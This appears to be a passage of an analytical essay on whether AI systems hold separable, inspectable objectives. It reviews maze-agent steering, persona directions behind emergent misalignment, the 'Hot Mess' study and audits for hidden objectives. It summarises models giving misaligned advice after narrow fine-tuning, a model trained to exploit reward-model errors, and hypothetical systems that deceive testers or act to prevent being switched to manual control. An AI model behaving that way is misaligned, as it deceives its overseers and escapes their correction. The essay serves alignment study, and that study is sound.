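
The researchers also recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

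Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, and that its representations of them are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". On this reading, motives to reach the cheese and the corner compete, and features of the maze affect which one wins. This differs greatly from the "two clean parts" that Shah had doubted, because the network has more than one goal and spreads at least one of them over many channels.

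However, it isn't clear that the edits change a goal. The channels record where the cheese is, so raising one of their values is like showing the agent cheese that isn't there. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. An agent whose goal was still to reach the cheese would respond to both edits as this one did. In the minimax program, the equivalent would be changing the board rather than the scores for winning and losing.

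The corner vector is a better candidate for a change of motive, because it strengthened the agent's pull toward the corner without hiding or moving the cheese. But the researchers computed it from a maze in which they had opened a path to a higher corner, so it may partly encode the information that such a path exists. An edit that made the agent seek a different kind of object, wherever that object was, would be a clearer case.

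The maze network therefore partly passes all three tests. The researchers located part of what directs the agent, and changing that part redirected the agent in mazes they had not used to find it. The redirection was less reliable the farther the target was from the agent's usual route.

### Directions for traits in language models

Language models have no target object like the cheese, so researchers have looked inside them for representations of character traits. At each layer, a model's activations for a word form a long list of numbers. A "direction" is another list of the same length that researchers can add to the activations or subtract from them. Doing this while the model writes is called steering.

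*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a standard method to find directions for 53 traits, including evil, sycophancy and humor. For each trait, the researchers instruct a model to answer questions in a way that shows the trait, and then in a way that does not. They average the model's activations over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. For example, if two activations averaged 3 and 1 in the evil answers and 1 and 2 in the others, the evil direction would be +2 for the first and −1 for the second.

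A model's ordinary helpful manner also seems to correspond to a direction. Anthropic's *assistant axis* links assistant-like behavior in several open-weight models to one direction in a "persona space" of possible characters.

A trait such as "evil" or "humorous" differs from an objective because it doesn't specify an outcome by which a model could compare plans. But a trait could function partly like an objective if changing one direction inside the model changed the outcomes the model pursued in many unrelated situations. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on misbehavior that spreads.

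### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the training data did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

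Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learned from the intent the code implied as well as the code itself.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions draw out far more misbehavior than others, and that activations from before the extra training could partly predict which ones. In Betley's experiments, questions in a format closer to the training data produced more misbehavior.

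Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behavior is "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". The CoinRun agent reliably goes to one place, but a model that recommends murder to one user and an overdose to another is harder to describe as pursuing a particular goal, unless the goal is as vague as doing harm.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice, and steered the model with each. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which they call "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations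 from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

Wang and colleagues think the original model had already learned this persona from the large amount of text it was trained on. Strengthening the persona makes bad advice more likely, so it is an easy way for training to improve the score, but it brings out the character's other traits too. The persona was also easy to suppress, since almost no misalignment remained after 35 steps of further training on secure code.

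However, their results do not show that a single feature controls misalignment. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire reduced its accuracy. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

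### Removing a persona without removing a skill

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) came closest to testing separability directly. Nadaf ran the same text through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, any difference in the activations came from how the model represented the speaker. These differences gave a subspace, or small group of directions, for each of four subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

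Nadaf fixed the subspace before any harmful training. Training on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no harmful training, raised misalignment to 45.4%.

That is strong evidence for a locatable cause in this model, but other results are evidence against a clean separation. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, although this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two measurements partly overlap. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

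Nadaf then tried to remove the model's standing tendency to misbehave while leaving its ability to portray a bad character on request. This is close to testing whether a goal and a capability are separate. The ability declined more than the tendency did, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the test was not very sensitive. Editing the model's parameters after training also failed. In one test, the misbehavior came back at the same dose of the persona as before the edit. All of the edits used the same method to translate directions into parameters, so a different method might work.

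The result of the control experiment with harmless intent may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's model, training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the same code with an educational purpose produced 4.5 to 8.0%. Intent measurably changed the first step of training, but it did not have the expected effect on what the model eventually wrote.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network involved. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads, components that move information between words, that contributed most to a misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all the copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's five heads with that of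 the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the researchers had not broken the model. But the percentages come from only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy.

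A direction can also keep working after further training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers found an honesty direction in an aligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model and then trained the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with the old honesty direction reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, and made the model more honest than it had been originally.

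The language-model results are strongest on the first and third tests, because the directions are easy to find and affect answers to a wide range of questions. They are weaker on the second. Wang's team and Nadaf checked that the steered models still wrote coherently, but they scored only answers to questions, and a model can give villainous advice without having a plan. They did not test whether a model could carry out a long task toward a different end.

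| Study | Located? | Does changing it redirect competent behavior? | Does the change hold in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | No | Only by retraining | Yes, after varied training |
| Mini and colleagues, maze | Partly, in 11 channels | Partly, though it may change a belief instead of a goal | Partly, best near the usual route |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Yes, as several features | Changes answers, with no test on long tasks | Yes, in several retrained models |
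| Nadaf, Qwen 14B | Yes, as a small subspace | Changes answers, but not separable from a related skill | Yes, on unrelated questions in one model |
| Haseeb and Tahir, Qwen 3B | Partly, in five heads | Reduces misalignment without removing it | Only nine prompts |

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If a model had a single wrong objective, one might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by asking them the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

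error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

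Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were tested on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

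In one experiment on learned optimizers, the researchers trained transformers of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it steadily over many steps. They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

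The LessWrong user RobertM objected to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The paper measures incoherence as a share of the error, so a model that hardly ever errs can still be almost completely "incoherent", while a rock, which always does the same thing, is perfectly coherent. RobertM also pointed out that the small transformers in the optimizer experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. Gemma 3 models also became more coherent with size on four of five groups of questions. In reply, a member of the paper's team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for alignment.

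*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers to a question than a short one can. This could explain the finding about longer reasoning, and it has little to do with the models. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which controls for difficulty but not for this effect.

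Even if the measurements are right, they are weak evidence about whether an objective is separable. A lookup table that loses at tic-tac-toe the same way every time has no variance but also no stored goal, while a minimax program that sometimes misreads the board has plenty of variance even though its goal is stored as three numbers in the code. The result also depends on what one measures. A delivery robot that always goes to the wrong depot, but by a different road each day, is consistent if one records its destination but not if one records its route.

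Most of the tasks also gave the models little opportunity to pursue a different goal. A science question has one correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues did not think that the models' training objectives differed meaningfully from what people wanted on these tasks. The moved coin in CoinRun tests this better, because the agent can competently head for either of two targets. A comparable test for a language model would give it a long task that it could complete competently in two ways, each serving a different goal, and count how often it chose the same goal.

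## Whether the danger and the remedies depend on a separate objective

Researchers have looked inside chess, maze and language networks without finding an objective as easy to read and replace as the three scores in the minimax program. That matters for safety if a system needs such an objective to be dangerous, or if people need one to make the system safe. Shah thought that the danger did not depend on such an objective but that some of the remedies did.

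### Catastrophes without search

Hubinger thought that a system would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Another forum commenter wrote that a system without a learned optimizer that went wrong in new situations did not seem like a huge problem, but that a powerful optimizer with an imperfectly aligned goal seemed "world-ending".

In the comments under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Wei Dai asked for a realistic example of a catastrophe without a mesa-optimizer, and Barnett had none ready. Wei Dai then suggested a more modest claim, which he thought was worth making even without an example: nobody should yet rule out a system that does not optimize but fails in a way more dangerous than total failure. The switch-case agent Barnett described a month later did not really provide the missing example, because its powerful version used searches.

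Large-scale harm does not obviously require search. Suppose a company uses the same network, a bundle of heuristics, to control the valves at a thousand chemical plants, and an unfamiliar sensor reading triggers the same wrong rule in all of them, which could cause a disaster. The staff could end it by switching to manual control, since the network would probably have no rule for preventing that. A system that plans could predict the switch and act to prevent it. Hubinger's claim is more plausible for catastrophes that people have time to resist than for those that are over before anyone notices.

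Shah described the risk as capabilities that generalize when the objective does not, and he did not mention search. He was replying to the comparison of the three prisoners, the best argument in the thread that a system can be dangerous even if most of the time it isn't searching.

### An hour of planning a day

One reader imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping, Carol would leave only if she came across an open door, and Bob lives like Carol except for one hour a day. He spends about half of that hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds, a little at a time, and the other half thinking hard in his cell before he goes to sleep about how to get out. The reader expected Alice to find a good plan sooner than Bob, but called this a difference of degree.

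To see why, suppose an escape takes 200 hours of preparation, and each of the prison's five layers of security fails by accident on one day in ten, independently of the others.

| Prisoner | Preparation per day | Expected time until escape |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 16 hours | About 12 days |
| Bob | 1 hour | 200 days |
| Carol | None | About 274 years, when all five layers happen to fail on the same day |

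Bob is also harder to identify than Alice. A guard who checks on him at ten random moments has a 65% chance of missing his hour of preparation entirely. Even a guard who checks during that hour may see only Bob looking out of a window. Barnett was probably right that very little of what people do is explicit optimization, but the same could be true of a dangerous AI system.

Bob's preparation accumulates only because he returns to the same goal every day. If he planned an escape on Monday, a bank robbery on Tuesday and a novel on Wednesday, he would take much longer to finish any of them. A part-time planner therefore needs a goal that persists between periods of planning. That goal need not govern everything the system does, but not every mixture of heuristics and search would have one.

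### Goals that change

Shah suggested that systems without a clean division between goal and capabilities might be more dangerous than those in the 2019 paper, because they could change their objective. They might also be safer, because people could "convince" them to adopt goals similar to human ones.

The parent who had compared a child's puzzle-solving to tree search was more worried, and thought it was dangerous to let an AI change its objective without some reason to expect it to arrive at the right values. One exception might be a system that optimized only mildly or followed norms, since people could shut it down before it did much damage, though a messy system might not stay mild or keep following norms. The parent guessed that Shah wanted to use such systems while they were weak and coordinate to avoid them once they became powerful. Shah replied that he was not proposing any course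 of action.

According to AI Impacts, Shah also believed that if misaligned AI led to extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved. A deception that lasts through months of testing seems to require an equally lasting purpose, even though people sometimes lie out of habit. The worst case Shah describes therefore looks more like Bob than like a system whose goals drift from week to week.

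### What researchers could do with a stored objective

Shah cared about the definition because "solutions often do depend on the definition". If every dangerous system fits the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer, researchers can try to build tools that find the mesa-objective in a network's parameters and check whether it is the one they want. Shah did not think this would work for a system like Bob. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* similarly argues that if systems meeting only weaker definitions are just as problematic, researchers need stronger methods to prevent them.

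A comment in the December 2019 thread, probably Hubinger's, describes an advantage if all the most worrying models search internally, at least as much as people do. Researchers may then be able to divide the models into pieces, either by designing them that way or by using tools to inspect them, so the feature that makes the models dangerous would also make them easier to fix.

Mikulik saw another benefit in knowing that a system makes decisions by evaluating outcomes against some standard. Any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere, and people who know how the system decides can expect the failures where the evaluation is not properly connected to the rest of the system. For example, in the puzzles where the Leela chess network's later layers overrode its evaluation, someone who had read only the evaluation would usually have predicted the wrong move.

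### Retargeting the search

Wentworth made the most direct proposal for using a separable objective in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Given good enough tools for understanding networks, he argued, people could skip complicated training schemes and "just retarget the search":

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim for, such as what its user intends.
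2. Find the internal search process, which has to be one that can accept different goals.
3. Rewire the search so that it uses this concept as its goal.

If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the objective directly instead of hoping that training produced the right one. It would not solve outer alignment, since somebody would still have to choose the objective. Wentworth expected that researchers would have to build the objective from the AI's own concepts and repeat the procedure during training, while the search was only partly formed. He did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong objective would mean "game over".

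The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts people can recognize and a search they can redirect. Wentworth noted that if there is no search, the system might not be very dangerous. That reassurance depends on Hubinger's view that dangerous capabilities require search, so someone who agrees with Shah about the risk cannot rely on it.

Shah called the proposal an interesting baseline but preferred some of the complicated schemes, partly because they do not assume a retargetable search, which he thought the systems that matter would probably lack, and partly because they can still help when the tools are poor. In debate, for example, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, one might point out that its opponent has active neurons related to synthesizing pathogens, even if nobody can find a search in either system.

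He also doubted that most of what needed changing would be in the search. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, and then most of the work lies in choosing which plans to consider, as Barnett had argued about people. Suppose a company trains an AI to increase sales, and researchers then change its goal to customers' welfare. If the AI still proposes a million ways to sell more, it will pick the one that is best for customers and may never consider advising them to buy less.

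Another commenter raised a similar objection about the chess engine Stockfish, whose search relies on heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If somebody changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would be useless, and somebody would probably have to compute a new table. The commenter expected most trained systems to depend on specialized shortcuts like these. A system redirected toward human values might then pursue them far less effectively than its rivals pursued the goals they were trained on.

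One participant replied that such specialized systems would not be artificial general intelligence, and that general intelligence accounts for most of the risk. The commenter answered that even general intelligences are better at some goals than others. People, for example, are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A different participant thought that people with the tools to retarget one system could probably retarget all the relevant ones, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

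Wentworth replied to Shah that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. This is a good answer for knowledge that serves many goals, such as a map, but not for Stockfish's endgame table.

In the exchange, Shah and Wentworth also found that they had been imagining different systems. Shah was imagining a system that consisted entirely of a search with one fixed goal, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth was imagining a system that calls on a general search whenever it has a problem to solve. Shah had not been counting such a system as a mesa-optimizer, because he could not see what its mesa-objective would be.

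Shah asked exactly what people would retarget. Wentworth replied that they should retarget only the outermost use of the search. If researchers set the goal of every search to Seattle, for example, a route planner could not first look for a way to Sacramento. Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly work this way and that, if it did, there was no very strong reason for retargeting to fail. But he still expected real systems to be more tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role.

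They disagreed about people as well. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already take on almost arbitrary goals. For example, someone he knew had been asked at work to find housing for 13 people with two days' notice and to ship books internationally by Christmas. But he also thought that most people rarely use this ability, and that someone with a permanently fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike a normal person. On this view, retargeting Bob would produce someone like Alice, with a goal that the researchers had chosen. This would be an improvement if they chose well, but a mistake would leave them with a more determined adversary.

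### Training for a clean separation

The parent suggested to Shah in 2019 that developers might be able to encourage a separate objective if training does not produce one by default. If a system with "two clean parts" would be safer and not much less efficient, developers could use transparency and verification to force a model into that form.

Mikulik thought that if AI progress came mainly from larger networks and more computation, AI systems would probably represent their objectives in much the way people do. If it came from elaborate designs, with separate components for processing observations and searching, he expected the objectives to be more explicit. He tentatively thought that systems with explicit objectives would be safer and easier to interpret, but that, given enough computation, systems that represented their objectives as people do would perform better.

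Large language models repeat a simple structure many times and get much of their ability from scale, so they resemble the case in which Mikulik expected humanlike objectives. Developers who insisted on separation might therefore have to accept a weaker system, while their competitors might not. The parent had foreseen this problem, suggesting that avoiding messy systems might require global coordination. Shah was more optimistic about understanding networks. According to AI Impacts, he expected this to become easier as networks became more powerful, because they would use more of the features that people use.

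A system could also start out with a separate objective and not keep it. Hubinger's main worry about inspecting learned objectives was that an objective might change in a feedback loop with the system's own optimization. For example, someone planning a career in medicine may discover in the process that they care more about research, which then changes their plans.

In such a system, a correct reading of the objective can soon be out of date, and the system can gradually undo a successful edit. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how much weight an AI gives to its users' wishes. The number is 0 after training, and researchers raise it to 1. If the AI's habits halve the number each time it makes a plan, the number will be only about 0.03 after five plans. To make the change last, the researchers would have to find and alter whatever reduces the number, which may itself depend on earlier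 plans. Wentworth's suggestion of retargeting repeatedly would help only if people could make the edits faster than the system undid them.

### Audits for hidden goals

More recent work looks for unwanted goals without first settling how a network stores them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, including Hubinger, gave a language model a hidden objective and tested whether other researchers could discover it. To create this objective, Marks and colleagues first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors.

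The model then exploited errors that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. A goal of doing whatever reward models score highly would explain this, but a separate habit for each rewarded behavior would not. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data.

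These audits do not assume a separable objective. The evidence that the model had a goal was that the goal predicted its behavior in new cases, which is how Shah defined the middle of his three levels of concern. The teams could use features inside the network as clues without finding a stored score or a search, and they did not have to replace anything. In 2026 experiments on personas, Nadaf also looked for an internal cause of misbehavior without assuming it was a utility function.

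However, the audit was easier than some real cases would be. The researchers had installed a single goal that they could describe in a sentence, so the teams had a definite answer to find. If a network has several partial goals, one sentence may not be enough, and an accurate report would have to describe which goal takes over in which circumstances. An auditor also has to test the network in the circumstances where a bad goal operates, and most tests of a system like Bob would find only Carol.

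People may be unable to predict what a system will do even if they have described its goals correctly. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the challenge as ensuring that an AI's motivations generalize safely to new situations on the first try that matters for safety. It argues that less humanlike motivations make this harder, because people will struggle to predict how such motivations apply in a given case. But it also describes how well current systems already generalize as somewhat reassuring. People can gather evidence of this generalization whether or not anyone finds a separate objective inside those systems.
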